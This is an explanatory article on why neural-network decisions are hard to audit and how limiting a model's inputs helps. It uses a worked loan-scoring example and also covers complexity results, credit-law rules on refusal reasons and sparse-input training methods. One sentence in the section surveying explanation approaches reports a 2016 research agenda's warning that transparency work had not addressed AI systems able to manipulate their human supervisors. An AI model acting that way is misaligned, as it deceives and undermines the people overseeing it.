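# Transparency of neural-network inferences and the use of few inputs to explain them

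## How a neural network reaches a decision and why the steps are hard to check

Transparency, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can follow and check how a model reached its output. Neural networks, which underlie most current artificial intelligence, are not very transparent. A network receives input variables, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or a fragment of a word. It multiplies and adds them over several rounds to produce a number that represents a decision, such as granting a loan, flagging a scan or picking the next word. Anyone who has the network can print out every multiplication, but can't find the reason for the decision in any single one.

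People often need to know the reason for a decision. A refused applicant may want to contest a false premise, and a hiring decision can be unlawful because of what it was based on, as Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The most common way to provide a reason is to make the decision, or its explanation, depend on few of the available inputs, a property called input sparsity. The appeal of this approach is easier to see after working through the arithmetic of one decision.

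### Units, weights and layers

A network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a unit as a small function that multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The input variables form the first layer, the output forms the last, and the layers in between are hidden. A network with more than one hidden layer is usually called deep (*Deep opacity and AI*, 2025).

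Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write the computation as one line, which every layer repeats:

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f( h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ ), starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x

Here x is the list of inputs, W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights leading into layer i, b⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the biases, and f is the activation function. For a yes/no decision, the last layer replaces the ReLU with a step function, which outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

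During training, a learning algorithm starts with initial weights, usually random ones, and compares the network's outputs on labelled examples with the correct answers. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. No one sets the weights by hand or assigns a role to each hidden unit. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each inference is a single pass of a new case through the layers.

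### A loan network with four inputs

Take an invented network that decides on loans from four yes/no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: x1, high income; x2, a missed payment; x3, long employment; x4, residence in a certain postcode. It has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x3 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x4 − x1)

The score is h1 − h2, and the network approves at a score of 1 or more. Written out in full, with the zeros, that makes thirteen weights and biases. Four yes/no inputs allow sixteen different applicants:

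| x1 income | x2 missed payment | x3 employment | x4 postcode | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **approve** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
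| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **approve** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **approve** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **approve** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **approve** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **approve** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

The network approves six of the sixteen possible applicants. Two applicants with low income, no missed payment and long employment, (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1), differ only in postcode, and only the one outside the postcode gets the loan. The same is true of (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). For the other six combinations of income, payment record and employment, the postcode does not affect the decision.

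Labelling h1 "strength" and h2 "risk" would be misleading. h2 is 0 for an applicant with a high income and a missed payment, (1,1,0,0), but 1 for an applicant with no missed payment and only the postcode input set to 1, (0,0,0,1). h1 is 1 for six different applicants, including one with only a high income, one with only long employment, and one with both and a missed payment, so an auditor who reads h1 = 1 in a log cannot tell which of the six applied.

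The weights are misleading in a similar way. The postcode always enters h2 with a weight of 1, but it lowers most applicants' scores by a point and has no effect on anyone with a high income and a clean record, because their h2 is zero whatever their postcode.

A short rule describes this network's decisions. The network approves applicants with a high income and no missed payment. It approves those with exactly one of these two advantages only if they have long employment and live outside the postcode, and it refuses those with neither. But this rule comes from the table, and no unit in the network computes "exactly one of the two", nor does any weight correspond to it.

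### Why one unit seldom means one thing

High income acts on both hidden units here, and each hidden unit responds to three inputs. This is a small example of a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the chapter that established the terminology, contrasts this with a local representation, in which one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Every connection strength also helps store many patterns, so the memory of one item has no single location. In today's large models, too, several concepts often share one unit.

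The chapter gives good reasons for building networks like this. Suppose a group of units encodes the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. The pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges as it moves, and the whole code gives its position more precisely even though each unit gives it less precisely. With n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, precision is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space multiplies precision by 32. This method fails when many dots are close together, because the active units no longer show which dots are present. Distributed codes also generalise without an added mechanism. If similar patterns represent chimpanzees and gorillas, changing the weights to record that a chimpanzee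 likes onions also changes the network's output for gorillas.

Both advantages make a network harder to audit. The information is in the combination of units, so examining them one at a time misses it, and a weight that matters for one case matters for many others. Hinton and colleagues also warned about networks that people wire by hand. Someone who put in all the connections may feel that they understand the network's behaviour, but if that behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, this understanding "can often be illusory". The "risk" label above is a small example of this illusion, in a network with two hidden units.

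### What an auditor may want to know

An audit can have at least three aims: to learn whether the network uses a forbidden input, to reconstruct how it reached one decision, or to predict its decisions on new cases. Each aim requires different work, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

Suppose the law forbids the use of postcode. Searching the formula for x4 will not show whether the network uses it, because an input can appear in a formula without ever affecting the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give a logical formula over five variables that contains the conditions "x1, or not x2, or x5" and "not x1, or not x2, or x5". Together these amount to "not x2, or x5", so x1 drops out. They propose testing behaviour instead, and call an input *useful* if changing it alone changes the output in at least one case.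 By this test the loan network uses postcode, because its outputs for (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1) differ. The test covers only the named variable, so a bank that replaced postcode with a branch number would pass.

Reconstructing one decision takes less work. For the refused applicant (0,0,1,1), long employment makes h1 equal to 1, the postcode makes h2 equal to 1, and the resulting score of 0 is one short of approval. Changing the postcode and running the network again confirms that the postcode decided this case. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that such a check takes little computation for any model that runs quickly, as long as the input has few possible values. For a yes/no input, two runs are enough. But a faithful reconstruction of one case can fail to show what happens in another. For the approved applicant (1,0,0,1), the postcode contributes nothing to h2, so an auditor who examined only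 this file would see no sign that postcode ever matters.

Prediction is the most demanding of the three because it requires knowledge of the network over the whole range of inputs. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls this global interpretability, while local interpretability concerns individual predictions. Anyone who has the table or the three-part rule can predict every decision of the loan network. Someone with the table can also check for forbidden use and reconstruct any decision by finding its row.

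### From sixteen rows to too many

Every additional yes/no input doubles the table. The times below assume a computer that evaluates a billion cases a second.

| Yes/no inputs | Rows in the table | Time to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | instant |
| 20 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

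A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 yes/no inputs, so a table with one row for each possible image would have a 237-digit number of rows. The number of rows grows even faster with the number of inputs when each input can take more than two values.

Testing a random sample of rows gives a fair idea of how the network behaves on average, but it reveals little about rare cases, which may be exactly what an auditor looking for a forbidden input needs to find. An alternative is to reason from the weights instead of the table. Barceló and colleagues studied how hard this is, assuming that all weights are known and all inputs are yes/no. They compared ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model: perceptrons, which have no hidden layers and apply a cut-off to a weighted sum, and a family of branching diagrams that includes decision trees.

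One question is whether changing at most k inputs would flip a given decision. For perceptrons and the branching diagrams, a computer can answer in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. For ReLU networks the question is NP-complete, so on the standard assumption that P differs from NP, no method can answer it quickly for every network. Another question, one of the first a regulator would ask, is how many cases a model approves once some inputs have fixed values. For the loan network, we can count the rows: two approvals out of eight inside the postcode and four out of eight outside. In general, such counting belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is harder still. It is just as hard for perceptrons as for deep networks, even though many people regard a perceptron's plain weighted sum as the model of openness. Only the branching diagrams allow a quick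 answer.

The proofs by Barceló and colleagues rule out a fast, general procedure for getting answers from a network's weights. These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse than the hardest network of its size. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of what people can understand.

### What "transparent" can mean

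Lipton separated three senses of transparency that people had been mixing. *Simulatability* requires that a person can take the whole model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but for deep networks nobody could guarantee in advance that the usual procedures would work on a new problem.

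Linear models are not necessarily more transparent than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree fails simulatability because a person can't work through the whole model, and a compact network may do better. Linear models can also lack decomposability, which requires each part of a model to make sense separately. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so anyone who read that weight by itself would draw opposite conclusions from two reasonable models.

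Zhang and colleagues reasonably object to making simulation a requirement for interpretability. Their definition counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although no developer could run it in their head. Linux is decomposable without being simulatable, because programmers wrote it in named parts with stated purposes. A schoolchild can simulate the loan network, but its hidden units have no plain meaning. It is therefore easier to predict what the loan network will do in a new case, and easier to find the part of Linux that handles a particular matter. Both tasks are hard with a large trained network. Even AlexNet, an image classifier now considered small, had 62 million parameters.

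### Why the weights are not enough

People who demand transparency often ask for access to a system, but access removes only one source of opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell named three, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises: secrecy by firms or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system itself. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert removes illiteracy, but complexity remains and affects the people who built the network as much as anyone else. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a remark from as early as 1999 that inspecting a network's weights and connections "yields little explicit information" about why it produced a certain result.

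In 2023 Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters arose from the training data. Søgaard then examined five properties that other writers had blamed for the opacity of deep networks: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden units without a given meaning, and training in small batches whose order matters. For each property, he took a model that everyone finds clear, such as a small decision tree, added the property, and checked whether the model became opaque.

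Size alone is enough to make inference opaque. A person cannot follow a decision tree with a million branches, even though each branch is easy to understand. People can follow small probabilistic classifiers, which use continuous values, and small decision trees, which are nonlinear, so neither property is enough to make inference opaque. A ReLU works like a tax that starts above a threshold. Small numbers of hidden units without a given meaning do not make inference opaque either, he argued, because science uses many convenient compound quantities, such as mass, the product of volume and density. Nor does training in ordered batches, because a random draw could in principle produce the same weights without any training. It does make training opaque, as much in a network of two parameters as in a large one, because each parameter depends on a long sequence of examples that nobody kept. Stein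 and Raidl likewise hold that full access to the learning process does not make it understandable, since small differences in the starting weights or the data can grow into large ones.

The comparison with mass is the weak part of Søgaard's argument, because mass has a settled role in physics while h1 has no role outside the loan network. Still, the loan network supports his main point, since its hidden units mean little but it is small enough that this does not matter. He went further and proposed, as a bold empirical hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque.

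In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers had every weight and set themselves the strict standard of deducing a network's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as one could estimate it by running test cases. They fully met this standard for a network with 10 parameters. They went through the regions of input space in which the network behaves linearly, one by one, and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less met the standard for a network with 32 parameters, but failed for one with 432, which handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute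 (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest), but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations accumulate.

ARC's standard is stricter than that of Søgaard, who asked only that an expert be able to say why an input leads to an output, so the 432-parameter network does not refute him. But it shows that the difficulty also arises in small networks. Going through linear regions one at a time fails for the same reason as the table of cases, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest on the problem, in which entrants receive a network's weights and try to estimate its behaviour with less computation than running it many times would take. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough even to match the efficiency of random testing on most of the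 larger networks in its own collection, all of which have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

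## Why explanations usually start by limiting the inputs

ARC's researchers had every weight of their 432-parameter network and still could not fully explain its accuracy. Limiting the inputs lets an auditor learn a lot about a network without explaining its weights. If a bank's network receives only three yes/no facts about each applicant, the auditor can run it on all eight combinations of answers and record the outputs, however many hidden units it has.

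The case for input sparsity consists of four claims that anyone can test:

1. Inputs usually have names that people understand, while hidden units do not.
2. If a network uses only k of the d available inputs, changing the other d − k can never change its output.
3. If the k inputs are all yes/no, a table with 2ᵏ rows contains the network's whole behaviour.
4. If the network uses only one or two numeric inputs, a plot shows its whole behaviour.

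The first claim depends on the data. The others are simple mathematics, though each has a condition that is easy to overlook.

### Inputs with names

A loan officer knows what a missed payment is and can check x2 = 1 against the bank's records, but has no record to check h2 = 1 against. Individual inputs are also meaningful and checkable in most data that comes in tables, such as loan applications and patient files, but not in images and text, where one pixel or word fragment means almost nothing by itself.

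The way an engineer reduces the number of inputs also affects whether they keep their names. Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa (2012), in *Making machine learning models interpretable*, distinguish feature selection, which keeps some of the original variables and discards the rest, from feature extraction, which computes new variables from the old ones. If an engineer compresses 200 measurements into two weighted sums and gives a network only those, neither input has a familiar name and both can depend on all 200 measurements. According to Vellido and colleagues, extraction is often unacceptable in medicine unless the result converts easily back into the original variables.

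They write that "almost no problem is interpretable in practice if all data attributes are retained". Their example is a classifier that tells two types of malignant brain tumour apart using three of almost 200 variables. It was a linear model without hidden layers, and it was both accurate and easy to read. The example shows that only a few of many available measurements may be needed, though other problems may need more than three.

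### A guarantee that does not depend on the hidden layers

If a network's output F(x) in case x depends only on the values x_S of a set S of k inputs, then F(x) = g(x_S) for some function g. If two cases x and x′ agree on every input in S, then x_S = x′_S, so F(x) = F(x′). This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, layers or training, so it holds for a network of any size.

An auditor can confirm from the first layer alone that a network ignores an input. Each input has its own row of weights in W⁽¹⁾. If the row contains only zeros, the input has no effect on the first hidden layer, and therefore none on the later layers, which receive only what the first one passes on. For a network with 1,000 inputs, 500 units in the first hidden layer and 10 inputs in use, a computer has to confirm 495,000 zeros, which takes a fraction of a second. A developer can simplify the check further by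 never supplying the other 990 inputs.

A non-zero weight is less informative than a zero weight, because it doesn't prove that the network uses the input. If a network has d yes/no inputs, an auditor may have to compare 2ᵈ⁻¹ pairs of cases, each differing only in one connected input, to find out whether the network uses that input.

The guarantee also covers only the network, and a bank's software usually processes the data before the network runs. Suppose the bank drops the postcode but keeps a "neighbourhood default rate", which its software looks up by postcode. An applicant who moves house may then get a different decision, even though the network has no postcode input. The default rate is a proxy, a variable that carries information about an omitted one. An auditor therefore has to trace each remaining input back to the raw data.

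### A table with 2ᵏ rows

Disconnecting the postcode from the loan network changes its second hidden unit to h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and leaves everything else as it was. The table now has 2³ = 8 rows:

| x1 income | x2 missed payment | x3 employment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **approve** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
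| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **approve** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **approve** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **approve** |

This network approves anyone who has at least two of three advantages: a high income, no missed payment and long employment. This rule is much easier to remember than the four-input network's. Yet the new network changes the decision for only two of the sixteen original applicants, (0,0,1,1) and (1,1,1,1), both of whom it approves. Dropping an input always halves the table, though it won't always simplify the rule this much.

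Three yes/no inputs have eight possible combinations, so a table listing a network's yes/no decision for each combination has eight rows. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the decision column, so the network computes one of 256 functions, even if it has a billion weights.

The questions that Barceló and colleagues proved hard in general are also much easier when k is small. With 20 yes/no inputs, a computer can fill in the whole table almost instantly and then count the approvals. People can handle far fewer inputs. Five yes/no inputs give 32 rows, which fit on a page, while ten give 1,024. The table grows even faster when each input has more possible values. Ten inputs with five values each give about 9.8 million rows.

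All of this assumes that the network uses the same k inputs in every case. A system that picks three of 100 inputs separately for each applicant may depend on all 100, because the three can differ between applicants. The choice of three may also depend on inputs that the system then discards.

### Plots, and the pneumonia patients with asthma

Numeric inputs such as age or blood pressure have too many values to list in a table. If a model uses only one such input, a curve shows everything the model does, to the precision of the plot. If it uses two, a surface or heat map does the same. With more inputs, plotting soon becomes impractical, because at 100 values per input, four inputs need 100 million points.

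Few useful models get by with two inputs. *Generalised additive models* offer a compromise, because they can use dozens of inputs but add up separate functions of one or two inputs each:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Someone can then look at the plots one at a time. *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2023) describes this family as a potential gold standard for interpretability, with results on yes/no classification of tabular data comparable to those of deep networks. Choosing which terms to include has been difficult, especially the pairs, since a model with 46 inputs has 1,035 possible pairs.

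The best-known argument for looking at the effect of one input comes from a 1990s medical project. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted most accurately, but a rule-learning program trained on the same patient records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

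*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes this case. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, because the networks had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody had noticed.

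Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with 46 inputs on pneumonia data. The effect of asthma was a separate term, so a doctor could see it and correct it without changing the rest of the model. The model was at least as accurate as a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that is hard to read.

This case is good evidence for showing the effect of each input separately, but weaker evidence for using few inputs, since the model used 46. An automatic procedure that kept only the most predictive inputs could well have kept asthma, because asthma did predict survival. Only someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could see the error, and the same mistake in the curve for an unfamiliar laboratory value might have gone unnoticed. The case is also a reason for caution about the first of the four claims, because everyone understood the word "asthma",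 but in these records it also indicated that the patient went to intensive care.

### What people can keep in mind, and what data costs

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. An item can be a chunk, meaning a familiar group such as the letters of a word. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments, focusing on those that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and put the limit at about four chunks.

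These figures are often used to justify short explanations, and they suggest that a refused applicant will struggle with a list of thirty factors. They don't show that a designer should use exactly four inputs, because people can combine several inputs into one chunk, and an auditor with a week and a spreadsheet doesn't have to memorize them. Experiments on people who use such models are better evidence of how many inputs to use than memory tests are.

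The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of research topics, treats how much information an explanation should give as an open problem. An explanation should inform readers without overwhelming them, and the best level of detail probably varies with the application. The catalogue suggests giving the major factors in a decision and what would have had to be different for another outcome, or providing an interactive report in which readers can ask for more detail.

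A more mundane reason to use few inputs is to save money and work, since someone has to collect each input, keep it current and correct its errors. The savings depend on how the data are collected. If an input requires its own blood test, leaving it out means one fewer test. The variables in the brain tumour example came from magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which records a whole spectrum at once, so leaving out most of them made the classifier easier to read but did not reduce the scanning needed.

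### How many reasons US credit law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons, but states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The match with Cowan's four is probably a coincidence, since the commentary gives no psychological grounds for the number.

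The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to disclose the credit score it used and related information. This includes up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the person is one of them. Listing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, which requires the lender to give the reasons for its own decision.

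Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually scored and include every principal one. But the lender needn't explain how a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". If "age of automobile" was a reason, the lender must say so, even though the applicant may not see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. A short list of named inputs can therefore satisfy the law and still leave the applicant puzzled.

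The CFPB also describes ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed. Here is an invented example with three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 32 | 2 |

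The lender would give the payment record as the first reason and income as the second. This method requires each factor to have its own number of points. That is true of an additive model but not of the original loan network, because the effect of its postcode input varies between applicants. A lender with such a network has to use another method, which the regulation allows if the results are substantially similar.

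None of these rules limits how many inputs a lender may use, so a lender can score 500 variables and report four. US credit law therefore supports short explanations much more clearly than it supports small models. Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a different approach. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct mistakes. The federal notice and the Colorado disclosure could be almost the same length for a network with three inputs, but for one with 500, the applicant would receive a few reasons under federal law and 500 entries under Colorado's.

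The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The agency's summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes narrower rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also describes the end of the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. Ending the test matters for proxies, because a lender can leave out race and still use variables that put one group at a disadvantage. The summary mentions no change to the rules on reasons for refusal. Two organisations challenged the amendments in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), but their complaint does not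 concern the number of reasons either.

### Few inputs, few weights and few active units

Researchers may call a network "sparse" because it has few inputs, few non-zero weights, or few hidden units active in any one case. None of these properties guarantees the others.

A network with three yes/no inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 4,000 weights, not counting biases, but a table with eight rows describes everything it does. A single unit that adds up 1,000 yes/no inputs has only 1,000 weights, but its table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. That unit is still easy to understand if all its weights are equal, because it just counts the inputs that are "yes". A function can therefore be simple because it has few inputs or because it has a regular structure.

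A decision can also depend on many inputs when few units are active. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), only h1 is active in the original loan network, and the network approves the loan. But h2 is zero only because the high income cancels out the postcode. If the income were low, h2 would switch on and the network would refuse. An auditor who ignored the inactive unit would miss this. Sparse weights and activity can still make the inside of a network easier to study, which is most useful when individual inputs carry no meaning.

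### How usual is it?

Limiting the inputs has never been the only route to an explanation. Vellido and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper to introduce nine others at a conference session on interpretable models. They gave a whole section to reducing the number of variables, but the nine papers took several routes:

- **Visualisation** turns data or a model into a picture. A self-organising map, for example, arranges similar cases near one another on a grid, though it distorts some of the distances.
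- **Rule extraction** replaces a classifier with if-then rules. Lisboa and colleagues distinguish methods that read the activity of hidden units from methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The rule for the loan network came from its table, so it belongs with the latter.
- **Similar examples**, or prototypes, explain a decision by comparing the new case with typical earlier ones, much as a doctor might compare a patient with textbook cases.
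- **Graphical models** draw each variable as a point and connect the variables that depend on each other directly.

AI-safety researchers soon adopted a similar list. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed transparency as an aid to people who oversee capable AI systems. It covered visualisation, measures of each input's influence, simple approximations near one decision, and graphical models, and named sparse models as "another approach". Sparse models here meant models simple enough for a person to inspect whole, such as short lists of rules, which is a broader idea than using few inputs. Taylor and colleagues also warned that transparency research had not yet addressed systems capable of manipulating their human supervisors.

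The Future of Life Institute's 2017 catalogue includes rule lists, graphical models, visualisation, examples and sparse approximations of a model's behaviour near a single decision, but has no separate entry for sparse models. The catalogue borrows heavily from the 2016 agenda, which cites Vellido and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

In 2023, Lisboa and colleagues listed six requirements for explanations: sparsity (meaning compactness), faithfulness to the model, stability across similar cases, comprehensibility, modularity and the ability to inspect the model. These surveys show that several other approaches also involve limiting the inputs. A short extracted rule contains only a few inputs, and methods that score the influence of inputs usually report the few with the highest scores. Explanation by similar examples is the main exception, because the reader has to compare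 whole cases. None of the surveys counts how often practitioners use each approach, so they can't show that limiting the inputs is the most common one.

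## Training a network to use one small set of inputs

A bank that wants its network to ignore the postcode can simply leave it out. A hospital with 12,000 gene measurements per patient has a harder task, because nobody knows in advance which genes matter. Its developers can let the training procedure choose by adding a charge for every input the network uses:

average prediction loss + λ × (number of inputs used)

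The loss measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers, and λ sets how much an input must reduce the loss to be kept. Training minimises the sum and produces a global selection, meaning one set of inputs for all cases.

Training removes input j by setting its whole row of first-layer weights, w_j, to zero. The number of inputs used is therefore the number of rows whose length ‖w_j‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is above zero.

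### Why counting inputs is hard

Treat the loan network's sixteen decisions as the correct answers, and charge 1 for each wrong decision. This table gives the fewest errors that any model can make with a given number of inputs:

| Inputs kept | Best choice | Errors out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (refuse everyone) | 6 |
| 1 | income or payment record | 4 |
| 2 | income and payment record | 2 |
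| 3 | income, payment record and either of the others | 2 |
| 4 | all | 0 |

If λ is below 1, it is best to keep all four inputs. Between 1 and 2, it is best to keep only income and payment record, and above 2, to keep none. Disconnecting the postcode changes two of the sixteen decisions, and the table shows that the bank could then drop employment too without making more errors.

An input's value depends on which others are present. Employment and postcode are each useless alone, and adding only one of them to income and payment record doesn't help. Adding both, however, removes the last two errors. A search that adds the most helpful input at each step would stop at two inputs and miss the model with no errors.

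Checking every set avoids this problem, and here there are only sixteen. But there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 50, and each would need its own trained network. Ordinary training can't reduce the number of inputs used, because it works by following slopes and this number has none. Changing a weight from 0.002 to 0.001, for example, leaves the number the same. Practical methods therefore replace it with a quantity that training can reduce gradually, or remove inputs after training.

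### Early methods: relevance and pruning

In the early 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed *automatic relevance determination*. It starts from the assumption that the weights leaving input j come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/α_j, where each input has its own α_j. In MacKay's version, this amounts to minimising

loss + ½ (α₁‖w₁‖² + … + α_d‖w_d‖²)

The procedure alternates between training the weights and re-estimating each α_j from them. If a row of weights stays small, its α_j grows and shrinks the row further, while a row that the data support keeps a small α_j. Neal averaged over many sampled networks instead of fitting a single one. The method produces a ranking of the inputs more often than exact zeros, so the user still has to choose a cutoff.

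Pruning starts from a trained network and removes parts of it. Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, describes a version that goes back to work by Alexander Gorban in 1990. The importance of input k in one training case is

|∂L/∂x_k · x_k|

An input's importance score is the slope of the loss L with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's value. It estimates how much the loss would change if the input became zero. The procedure averages the score over the cases, removes the least important input, retrains the network and repeats. When the loss exceeds a set limit, it restores the last acceptable network. Gorban also averaged the scores over several rounds of training, because the slopes vary so much between rounds that a score from a single round depends heavily on when pruning starts.

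Pruning can remove hidden units instead of inputs. In *Neural Feature Governance*, Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué (2026) cut a network for handwritten digits to as few as 8% of its original units, but did not limit which pixels could affect the result.

### Charging for all of an input's weights together

Most later methods build selection into training. A common penalty, *ridge*, adds up the squared weights. It shrinks weights but seldom makes them exactly zero, because its slope fades as a weight gets close to zero. The *lasso* adds up absolute values instead, and its slope stays the same however small the weight, so many weights do reach zero. But the lasso treats every weight separately, and an input with 50 outgoing weights remains in use if just one of them survives. The *group lasso* solves this by charging for the length of each input's row:

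λ (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖w_d‖)

Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, combine the last two. Their charge for input j is

(1 − α) × (sum of the absolute weights in w_j) + α‖w_j‖

where α lies between 0 and 1. The group part removes whole inputs, and the lasso part removes single connections from the inputs that remain. A ridge penalty keeps the weights in later layers small.

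Each training step, with step size γ, has three parts:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the loss and the ridge penalty.
2. Move every first-layer weight towards zero by γλ(1 − α), stopping at zero.
3. Multiply each row by 1 − γλα/‖w_j‖, or set it to zero if this factor is negative.

Suppose γλ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so that both amounts are 0.1. After the gradient step, one input has the weights (0.4, −0.5, 0.05). The second part turns them into (0.3, −0.4, 0), a row of length 0.5, and the third multiplies that row by 0.8, giving (0.24, −0.32, 0). Another input has the weights (0.15, −0.12, 0.05), which the second part turns into (0.05, −0.02, 0). The length of that row is about 0.054, which is less than 0.1, so the third part sets the row to zero and the network no longer uses the input.

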